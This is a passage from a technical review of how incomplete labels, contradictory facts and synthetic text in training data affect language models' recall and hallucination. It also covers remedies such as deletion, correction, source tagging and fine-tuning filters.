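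The harm depends on whether the student writes the row or the paragraph. A student that lists the paragraph's facts learns from this pair to leave out engineers, while one that writes the paragraph from the row learns to invent them. The second kind of error probably occurred in the restaurant descriptions in the study by van der Lee and colleagues. Researchers have more carefully measured the harm to students that list facts.

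### Precision and recall

Relation extraction is the task of listing the facts in a text as triples of subject, relation and value. "The Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1932, cost £40,000 and is 503 metres long" yields three triples, including (Tarnwick Bridge, opening year, 1932).

Suppose a model returns the correct year but the wrong length, 530 metres. One of its two triples is right, so its precision is 1/2. It found one of the three triples in the sentence, so its recall is 1/3. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.4. Precision falls when a model outputs facts that are not in the sentence, and recall falls when it misses some that are.

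### Removing labels from true sentences

*The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, 2024) defines a hallucination as a triple that a text expresses but its annotation lacks. It calls a hallucination relevant if the model has to extract its relation, and irrelevant otherwise. If the task covers only birth dates, a birth date missing from the annotation is relevant, and a remark that the person was an astronaut is irrelevant.

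Their controlled test used WebNLG, a dataset of short texts, each annotated with one to seven triples. They left the texts unchanged and deleted one random triple from each annotation that had at least two, which removed 28.1% of all triples. They then trained the same extraction model five times on the complete annotations and five times on the reduced ones, and tested every trained model on complete annotations.

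| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts, complete labels | 93.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Short texts, 28.1% of labels deleted | 91.4 | 73.9 | 81.7 |
| Short texts, each with an unlabelled second text added | 93.1 | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| Short texts with irrelevant additions | 92.6 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| Documents, fuller labels | 89.9 | 68.8 | 77.9 |
| Documents, sparser labels | 94.9 | 29.6 | 45.1 |

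Recall fell by 19 points and precision by less than 2. For the third row, the researchers kept every label but attached an unrelated text whose facts were unlabeled. Recall fell just as far, so having fewer labels to learn from cannot explain the drop.

Frequency matching explains why a model trained on incomplete annotations misses more triples. For each triple in a text, the model in effect estimates the probability that the annotation lists it, and this estimate settles at the share of similar triples that the annotations list. Each unlisted triple therefore lowers the estimate for similar triples, and the model reports only triples whose estimate is high enough. Precision holds up because nothing in the data rewards the model for reporting facts that a text doesn't contain.

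The way the researchers deleted labels may have made the damage worse. In a text with n triples, each triple keeps its label with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 6/7 for seven triples but only 1/2 for two. If a program reports a triple when its probability exceeds one half, every triple in a two-triple text is right at the threshold. If the same 28.1% of labels had been deleted evenly, each triple would have kept its label with probability about 0.72, and recall might have fallen less. A real generator could also cause more harm than this test did. If it always left out the same relation, such as the cost of a bridge, the student would learn never to report costs, even if few labels were missing overall.

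The last two rows of the table compare two versions of a dataset of longer documents. DocRED has 12.5 triples per training document, and Re-DocRED, a later version with more complete annotations, has 28.1, so DocRED lacks about 56% of the triples. For every 100 triples in the test documents, the model trained on Re-DocRED reported about 77 and got 69 right, while the model trained on DocRED reported 31 and got 30 right, so its recall was less than half as high. This comparison is less controlled than the deletion test because the two versions may also differ in which relations they cover, and Rogulsky and colleagues say that they can't verify the cause.

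An incomplete test set can hide the damage. On DocRED's own test documents, which have the same gaps as its training data, the model trained on DocRED had a recall of 59.8%, twice its recall on the fuller annotations. Its precision on DocRED's test documents was only 67.5%, apparently because correct triples that the annotators had left out were counted as mistakes. A developer who tested on a held-out part of a generated dataset would be misled in the same way.

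### Additions that the task ignores

To test irrelevant additions, Rogulsky and colleagues used five prompts to have Llama 2 insert extra information into the WebNLG texts. For example, it added the area codes and water area of Akron, Ohio, to a sentence about the city's height, area and population density. Recall fell by 2 points on average over the five datasets. The extraction task has a fixed list of relations, and training teaches the model to ignore everything else, so adding unrelated information has little effect.

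The small loss that remained may come from the longer texts, or from relevant facts that Llama 2 accidentally added. A dataset about cities might well list area codes, for instance. The researchers also checked whether the model had learned to ignore the ends of texts, where much of the added material might be. They joined pairs of test texts and found no significant difference in recall between the models trained with and without the additions.

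This reassuring result does not carry over to pretraining. Pretraining has no list of relations, so the model is trained to predict an invented area code just as it is trained to predict the rest of the sentence.

### What did the damage

The study measures the harm from incomplete labels, although the paper's title and abstract attribute the lost recall to hallucinations. The additions that lowered recall were ordinary statements in existing texts, neither false nor written by a model. They became "hallucinations" when the researchers deleted their labels, attached a second text, or chose the sparser of two annotations. The study supports a warning about generated text only to the extent that generators add relevant facts without recording them in the label, and it doesn't estimate the effect of false facts. If a text and its label both gave the bridge's opening year as 1923, a student could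 learn to extract opening years from them even if that year were wrong.

Incomplete pairs, in which the text states facts missing from its list of triples, are fairly easy to find. Rogulsky and colleagues tested an entailment model on whether the list implied the whole text. On a balanced set, the model accepted 94% of the texts with complete lists and an estimated 10% of those with unlisted facts, based on its precision.

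The results are less clear in a test that used text and labels written by a model. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) had one model write single-sentence radiology reports with labels and a second model correct the labels. They then trained extraction models on expert-labelled sentences alone, and on the same sentences plus about 30% generated ones. No generated label referred to anything absent from its report. To look for missing labels, they listed the 500 most frequent terms of each type in the expert data and counted how often these terms appeared unlabelled in the generated reports.

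| Type of label | Estimated share missing | Recall, expert only | Recall, with generated | Precision, expert only | Precision, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23% | 93.9 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Finding present | 53% | 79.2 | 72.7 | 92.2 | 91.0 |
| Finding absent | 43% | 94.5 | 91.9 | 96.4 | 92.2 |
| Finding uncertain | 45% | 69.4 | 74.1 | 83.1 | 81.8 |

Shetty and colleagues think missing labels caused the losses. The second row fits that explanation, since recall fell much more than precision, but in the third row precision fell more. Recall rose in the fourth, though only 41 test sentences contained uncertain findings. A stronger objection is that a model trained only on generated sentences had a recall of 80.1% for findings that were present, slightly better than the one trained on expert labels. If half the generated labels had been missing, its recall should have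 collapsed, as it did on DocRED. The estimate that half were missing is probably far too high. The count ignored context, as the researchers acknowledge, so it could treat "effusion" as an unlabelled finding even in "no effusion".

Imperfect pairs can also help when good ones are scarce. When only 50 expert-labelled reports of uncertain findings were available, adding 50 generated ones raised F1 from 60.5 to 71.0, averaged over five runs.

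### Pairs that are false but consistent

Whether a text and its label agree is a separate question from whether they are true. Suppose a student model is trained on a passage about the Tarnwick Bridge, which opened in 1932, and learns to answer when the bridge opened.

| Year in the passage | Year in the answer | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1932 | Take the answer from the passage |
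| 1923 | 1923 | Take the answer from the passage |
| 1923 | 1932 | Disregard the passage and answer from memory |
| 1932 | 1923 | Disregard the passage and answer falsely |

The text and label in the second pair agree with each other but are false about the world. Some researchers make such pairs on purpose. In *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, Song, Park and colleagues (2024) did this for news summaries by replacing a name in both the article and its summary, so that "Daniel Radcliffe" might become "Rupert Grint". They chose names that the pretrained model already tended to predict, because a model often writes a name it learned in pretraining instead of the one in the article.

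The score was the probability that a model gave to the original name after reading the original article, minus the probability it gave to the new name after reading the altered one. A model that followed both articles equally well would score 0. PEGASUS, a summarization model, scored 0.734 after ordinary fine-tuning on XSum, a set of very short news summaries, and 0.132 with the new method. It stayed as faithful to unaltered articles, scoring 33.3 on an automatic measure with the new method and 32.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. So training on statements that were false about the world made the model better at reporting what an article contained.

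In an earlier study, *Counterfactual Data Augmentation improves Factuality of Abstractive Summarization*, Rajagopal, Shakeri and colleagues (2022) report that training on altered summaries improves factual accuracy. They changed names in the summary and left the article as it was, so a bus driver called Philip in the article became Norton in the summary. Such a pair is inconsistent on its own, but they also added the instruction "Generate a wrong summary" to the end of the article, which makes the altered summary a correct response.

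Like the guidebook's name in the first section, the instruction lets the model predict when errors will come. The share of summary sentences that an entailment model judged to follow from the article rose from 61.0% to 63.9% on CNN/DailyMail news and from 10.2% to 11.9% on XSum. The falsehoods themselves may not have caused these gains, because the share also rose, by 3.2 and 1.0 points, when the researchers instead replaced nouns with broader ones, such as "vehicle" for "bus", under the instruction "Generate a general summary". The results include no model trained on wrong summaries without the instruction, so they don't show how much harm wrong summaries do when nothing marks them.

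Song and colleagues offer some evidence on that harm from a baseline method that removes training summaries with names that don't appear in the article. Filtering raised the faithfulness score from 32.9 to 33.5 and lowered the gap between original and altered articles from 0.734 to 0.681, but it also reduced overlap with the human-written summaries, many of which contain such outside details.

Studies of question answering also alter passages, as Song and colleagues altered articles. *DisentQA* (2022) made 30,653 training examples by replacing the answer wherever it appeared in a passage, and *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trained on questions whose passages mostly contradict what the model has memorised. The largest such set covered here is *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which has 99,094 examples made by replacing names, dates and numbers with others of the same type.

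Making a text and its label agree takes care. All 200 of the examples that Ju and colleagues audited passed automatic checks, including a check that the original answer no longer appeared in the passage. The true failure rate could still be about 1.5%, and the audit covered only the half of the data that came from the SQuAD question set. In one of the paper's printed examples from the other half, the question is which island group uses the rufiyaa. The new answer is Sri Lanka, but the altered passage still says the Maldives. If that snippet is accurate, training on the pair teaches a model to disregard the passage, which is the opposite of the dataset's purpose. A substitution can also make a passage contradict itself, as with a man born in "Amritsar, Illinois".

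Consistent false pairs have a limit even when the substitution works. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning taught a model to use the information it was given, but not to recognise when that information was irrelevant to the question. These pairs also suit only training where the passage is input and the loss covers just the answer. In pretraining, the model would learn to predict the false passage too.

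### Generating examples whose labels fit

Natural language inference, the task that entailment models perform, illustrates the value of consistent labels. When a model writes a pair of sentences to fit a chosen label, such as "contradiction", the pair often does not match that label.

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used two steps to keep text and label consistent. While training their generator, GPT-2, they also gave it each example's second sentence with a wrong label and added a penalty of −ln(1 − p) for every token, where p is the probability the generator gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.01 when p is 0.01 and 2.3 when p is 0.9, so the generator learned not to write sentences that suited a different label. They then used a classifier trained on the human data to discard every example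 whose label it gave a probability of 0.95 or less. The sizes they report imply that about 40% of five million examples remained.

One study trained BERT on 549,000 examples each of unfiltered generated data, filtered generated data and the original human data. Accuracy on the standard test was 75.4% with the unfiltered data, 88.6% with the filtered data and 90.5% with the human data. Using 808,000 unfiltered examples raised accuracy only to 75.7%, so more of the same bad pairs barely helped. Not all of the 13-point gain from filtering comes from better labels, because the filter also removed ungrammatical text. Some bad labels also got through. In a second dataset made the same way, one label wrongly states that young inhabitants "brought up knowing nothing else" implies that they grew up "knowing of nothing".

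Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, changed the text and the label together. A model made a small edit to the first sentence of an example to reverse its relationship to the second. In one case, it moved two boys on a trampoline indoors and left the second sentence, "The boys are outside", unchanged. The training data included only examples that every model on a panel of judges approved. The trained classifier got both the original and the edited version right for 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary examples fell about a point, to 88.4%. The same procedure produced the test pairs, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its style of editing.

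*Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (Monfared, Flek and Karimi, 2026) gives the most direct recent comparison of checked and unchecked generation. In its task, a model reads a review such as "The gnocchi was delicious but the cheesecake was dry" and has to mark "gnocchi" as positive and "cheesecake" as negative. The same model generated reviews for this task with and without a checking stage. Each term had to appear in the review exactly as specified, so "soup" failed where the review had "udon soup", and a model then checked whether the sentiments matched. A separately trained model judged the results. It found the right terms in 78% of the checked reviews and 44% of the unchecked ones, and both the right terms and the right sentiments in 34% and 18%. These figures include the judge's own mistakes.

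Students trained only on generated reviews had F1 scores of 39.2 with checking and 31.3 without on finding terms with their sentiments. Training on human-labelled reviews gave 78.8. When the researchers mixed generated and human-labelled reviews in equal numbers, the scores were 79.6 with checking and 78.3 without. Doubling the number of generated reviews in the mixture lowered both scores by more than a point. The checked generator also copied the style of real reviews, which may account for part of its advantage.

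## Choosing what to remove, correct, reweight or keep

A search of a large corpus turns up more contradictions than people can check, so a developer has to choose which to check first. The number of errors is a poor guide. Suppose 1,000 pages give the opening year of a famous bridge, and 50 of them give various wrong years. A model that matches frequencies gives the right year a probability of 0.95. If only 12 pages give the opening year of an obscure bridge, and seven of them copy the same misprint, the model's most probable answer is wrong, although far fewer pages contain errors.

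It therefore makes sense to group statements by fact, count the versions of each, and start with facts whose most common version has only a narrow lead. Among these facts, errors that agree with one another matter most. Krestnikov found no preference for the truth over a single coherent false rule at any model size, so developers can't count on training to correct such errors. To find a mistake that every page repeats, they have to check a sample of facts against an outside reference.

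Machine-written text should come next, because one bad prompt may have produced thousands of errors and the developer can generate that text again. It is also better to check what a passage asserts before its figures. In the bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, the ten of twelve test prompts that never mentioned arson produced 13 of the 15 false claims about arrests. When the prompt asked for a public briefing, seven of nine answers contained such a claim.

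### What deletion removes

Suppose a corpus has a million statements, of which 33,000 contradict another statement. A detector finds 70% of these, but half of the statements it flags are false alarms, about the same share as for Semnani and colleagues' program on random Wikipedia facts. The developer deletes every flagged statement.

| | Before | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted by another statement | 33,000 | 23,100 | 9,900 |
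| Not contradicted | 967,000 | 23,100 | 943,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 46,200 | 953,800 |
| Share contradicted | 3.3% | 50% | 1.04% |

The share has fallen by two-thirds, but the table doesn't show what happened to the facts. Suppose the 33,000 statements form 16,500 pairs, each with one true and one false side, and the detector flags each side independently. It removes both sides of 8,085 pairs, so the corpus no longer mentions those facts. It removes one side of 6,930 pairs, and in half of these the false side remains. It leaves the other 1,485 pairs untouched.

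A second search would find only 2,970 statements that still have a contradicting partner, or 0.31% of the corpus. That figure is misleadingly low, because the deletion also removed the true statements that would have exposed 3,465 of the remaining false ones. To remove 11,550 false statements, the developer has also deleted 34,650 others, most of them true.

Deletion of this kind may not change a model's answers either. In the earlier example with 70 pages for 1932 and 30 for 1923, deleting 70% of each group leaves 21 pages and 9, so a model that matches frequencies has fewer pages to learn from but still gives 1932 a probability of 0.7.

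The detector is more likely to flag a correct statement if it reflects a recent change. Suppose 50 pages name the bridge's former owner and one new page names the current owner. Nearly every passage that a search returns for the new statement will contradict it, while a search for any of the old statements may return 15 passages that all agree. A developer can spot these errors by comparing the dates of deleted and surviving pages, and by testing the trained model on facts that changed recently.

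Deletion works best when the developer can identify a bad source, such as a batch of unfaithful paraphrases, and remove all of it. It takes little work and adds no new errors. In the bushfire experiment, replacing the false posts with neutral text reduced false claims about as much as correcting them did, though corrected posts also give the model the correct facts.

### Correcting

In an earlier example, 70 documents contained the true year, 1932, and 90 contained 1923, because a developer had paraphrased each of 30 wrong pages twice. The table shows how several treatments would change the probability that a frequency-matching model assigns to 1932.

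| Treatment | Documents with 1932 | Documents with 1923 | Probability of 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all of them | 70 | 90 | 0.44 |
| Delete 70% of each version | 21 | 27 | 0.44 |
| Delete the 60 paraphrases | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Give the paraphrases a weight of 0.1 | 70 | 36 (by weight) | 0.66 |
| Correct the paraphrases | 130 | 30 | 0.81 |
| Change every page to the majority year | 0 | 160 | 0 |

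Correcting a document shifts the margin by two, because it removes a false statement and adds a true one. Correcting 11 documents is enough to put 1932 back in the lead, whereas deletion would take 21.

Correction requires knowing which version is right, and in the last row a majority vote picks the wrong one. Counting only the original pages would give a 70 to 30 majority for the right version, which is a good reason to record which page each paraphrase came from. After a wrong correction, every page agrees, so the contradiction rate drops to zero and only an outside reference can reveal the mistake.

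Partial corrections can also introduce contradictions. If a page says that the bridge opened "in 1923, five years after the Great War" and a program changes only the year, the new year no longer matches the rest of the phrase. Running the detector again on corrected pages should catch many of these contradictions.

### Marking the source

A developer who doesn't know which of two conflicting claims is right can keep both and put a label, such as a web address, in front of each document. Like the guidebook's name in the earlier example, the label can let a model predict which documents will give the wrong years.

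Fine-tuning experiments suggest that models can learn which labels to rely on. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave famous people made-up aliases. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of who each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Every statement began with one of two random strings, one marking statements that always agreed with the answers and the other marking statements that never did.

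The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions. It later answered questions about those aliases better when the statements had carried the reliable string. The effect was small but held over 20 runs, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. It weakened when the strings matched the truth less consistently. In one test, the model answered better after training on statements with a string it had never seen than on statements with the reliable string, which the researchers couldn't explain. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with two invented news sources that described the same chatbots differently. In every condition, the fine-tuned model gave the answers of the more reliable source.

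The pretraining evidence concerns useless text, not false text. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of a corpus with biographies of so many people that a model could hardly learn any of them, and measured how much it learned from the rest. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model could store up to 20 times less useful knowledge. They then put a special token in front of every useful biography, without telling the model what it meant. This reduced the loss to a factor of two, and eliminated it when each useful fact appeared 300 times.

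Adding web addresses also speeds up pretraining on ordinary text. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the address before each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%, so that the model also works without one. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) got the same speed-up from a finely graded quality score, while a score with only three levels made no difference. The gains were small after the full training run, when average accuracy on nine tests was 46.7% with neither, 47.3% with the fine score and 47.7% with addresses.

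These pretraining studies don't test contradictory facts, and the quality score rates educational value, so a well-written textbook passage with the wrong year would score highly. If labels are to help with contradictions, doubtful pages probably also need to be kept out of the unlabelled last stage, where they would teach the model to match frequencies again. Asking the trained model the same questions with and without a label shows whether its answers depend on the label.

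Labels can also help a developer trace errors after training. *DebugLM* (2026) links tags to parts of the training data so that the model can indicate which part a behaviour came from. Whether this works with millions of overlapping sources is an open question.

### Marking the date

For facts that change, a date is more useful than a source. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that Google's T5 model recalled such facts better when its training text began with the date than when it was only trained on more news. The dated model also took less compute to update. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate components on text from successive periods, so the model can answer a question about a given year using only the components trained on text up to that year.

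Giving a document the wrong date may be worse than giving it none. According to *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (2022), documents first published on paper and digitised later may carry the wrong date. A 1950 newspaper scanned in 2015 and given that date might teach a model that the bridge still charged sixpence in 2015. Dates don't help with facts that never change, such as the year the bridge opened.

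### Changing the weight

Down-weighting a doubtful source has much the same effect as deleting part of it, but the model still trains on all the text. Like deletion, it does nothing to resolve a contradiction if it applies equally to both sides. A developer can also up-weight statements known to be true by repeating them.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* tested repetition in fine-tuning on invented biographies that contained no contradictions. It measured hallucination as the share of freely generated biographies with false details. Repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training reduced hallucination by about 40% in a small T5 model. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current language models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages did not help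 any of the models. The researchers also warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts in answers to unrelated questions, so developers should check for this.

A model can give a wrong answer even when no page in its training data contains that answer. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to common facts crowding out rare ones. If a corpus mentions one brand's red shoes 1,000 times as often as another brand's blue shoes, a model may learn that shoes are red, whatever the brand. Deleting contradictions can't fix this kind of error because the corpus has no contradictions to delete.

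PretrainRL identifies the wrong answers that a model tends to give to each kind of question. It pairs every true answer with five of these wrong answers, then trains the model to raise the probability of the true answer relative to them. The loss also includes ordinary next-token prediction on the true answer. Despite its name, PretrainRL is a form of continued pretraining that starts from a finished model. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known subjects.

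| Model | Before | Next-token prediction only | Paired answers only | Both (PretrainRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 15.7% | 50.2% |

For the two Qwen models, most of the gain came from training on the true answers. The models also seem to have been trained on the questions used to test them, so the scores show how well they absorbed the facts they were given. Liu and colleagues see no noticeable loss of other abilities, but the smallest model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 83.6% to 81.0%, although it improved on a harder mathematics test. The method also needs a verified answer to every question. The researchers removed PopQA questions with more than one answer, so the results don't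 show how the method handles contradictory text.

### Leaving statements alone

Many contradictions are not worth removing or correcting. A few scattered errors about a fact that thousands of pages get right won't change a model's most probable answer, and removing true text that a search flags by mistake could do more harm than the errors. Pages that disagree because they report different opinions, cover different dates or describe different people or things that share a name need no changes if they keep the words that distinguish them.

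The decision can go wrong later, for instance if a developer paraphrases the corpus and copies one of the errors many times. Sampling many answers from the trained model, and not only its most probable one, would show an error becoming more common before it becomes the most probable answer.

### Facts that are new to the model

Fine-tuning needs a different rule because even true statements can do harm there. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked each question with ten prompts, took 17 answers per prompt, and counted the fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of true answers with different shares of unknown facts, and measured hallucination by its wrong answers to other questions.

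The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on the test questions peaked at 43.0% early in training and fell to 38.8% once the model had learned every example. When all the training facts were unknown, the model lost much of what it had known. At the early peak, it correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had always got right before fine-tuning, but by the end it answered only 55.8%.

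Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

That study used one model, which is now old. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found the same effect with invented people and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and repeated their main experiments on models of up to 32 billion. The harm was worst when every fact of one type, such as everyone's university, was new, and accuracy on that type of question fell by more than half. Keeping some familiar facts of the same type in the training set made the drop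 smaller, and adding a few familiar facts near the end of training reversed much of it. A developer who must include new facts should therefore mix them with familiar ones of the same type.

### Filtering by what the model already holds

If training on unfamiliar facts harms a model, text the model wrote itself might be safer than text that people have verified. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared the two on biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, using three models of about 7 billion parameters each. The verified text came from Wikipedia. For the model-written text, each model wrote ten answers to prompts about the same subjects.

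A program split the answers into single claims and applied either an external or an internal filter. The external filter kept a claim if an entailment model classified it as supported by the Wikipedia page. The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity while the model processes it. The researchers trained the probes on separate subjects, using labels from the external filter. They kept equal numbers of claims in each condition, because shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors. Another model joined the remaining claims into new training texts.

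The table shows the share of claims that Wikipedia supported when the fine-tuned models wrote biographies of people who were not in the training set.

| Fine-tuning data | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia text, internal filter | 66.9% | 42.6% | – |
| Model-written, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
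| Model-written, external filter | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model-written, internal filter | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

Across all three subjects and all three models, model-written text with the internal filter beat Wikipedia text by 12 to 37 points. It also beat model-written text with the external filter, by 0.1 to 8 points, even though the external filter had produced more accurate training data.

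Despite these gains, the fine-tuned Mistral gave less correct information. Its biographies contained about 10 claims on average, down from 63 before fine-tuning, and it declined to answer 29% of the time. By a rough calculation, the biographies it did write averaged about 8 correct claims, down from about 19, and 2 or 3 wrong ones, down from 44.

The internal filter may cause confirmation bias by keeping claims the model is wrongly sure of. The probe's external training labels give some protection, but they come from other subjects. The filter can also reject true claims. For Llama 2, it rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, which is why one cell in the table is empty. The tests don't show how serious the confirmation bias is, because they cover people who were not in the training data and report an average, which can rise even as particular errors become more firmly fixed. A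 developer could find out by setting aside claims that pass the probe but fail the external check, and asking the model about them before and after fine-tuning.

The researchers note that the method is of little use in a field the model knows nothing about, because the model would mostly learn to decline to answer. It suits a developer who wants a model to stop making things up, but a developer who wants to teach a model the contents of a new manual would do better to use continued pretraining on several faithful rewrites and check the model's answers against the manual.

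### What to record about a corpus

According to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from, developers often conceal their data for business reasons. Even a developer who can't publish a corpus can publish a record of it. A useful record would include:

- **Sources:** the share of text from each, when the developer collected it, and whether its dates refer to writing or to scanning.
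- **Machine-written text:** the model and prompt that produced it, the number of versions per source, and a link from each version to its source.
- **Faithfulness checks:** the method, the pass rate, and what people found in a sample that passed.
- **Pseudo-labels:** the teacher, the selection rule, the number of rounds, and the teacher's accuracy on a human-labelled sample of the same kind of text.
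- **Contradictions:** the number of facts sampled, the statements for and against each, and the detector's rates of missed cases and false alarms.
- **Treatment:** how many statements the developer deleted, corrected, labelled or reweighted, the rule for deciding which side was right, and a sample of the deleted text.
- **Tests of harm:** the altered facts, the corruption ratios, and the results of a control model trained on corrected text.
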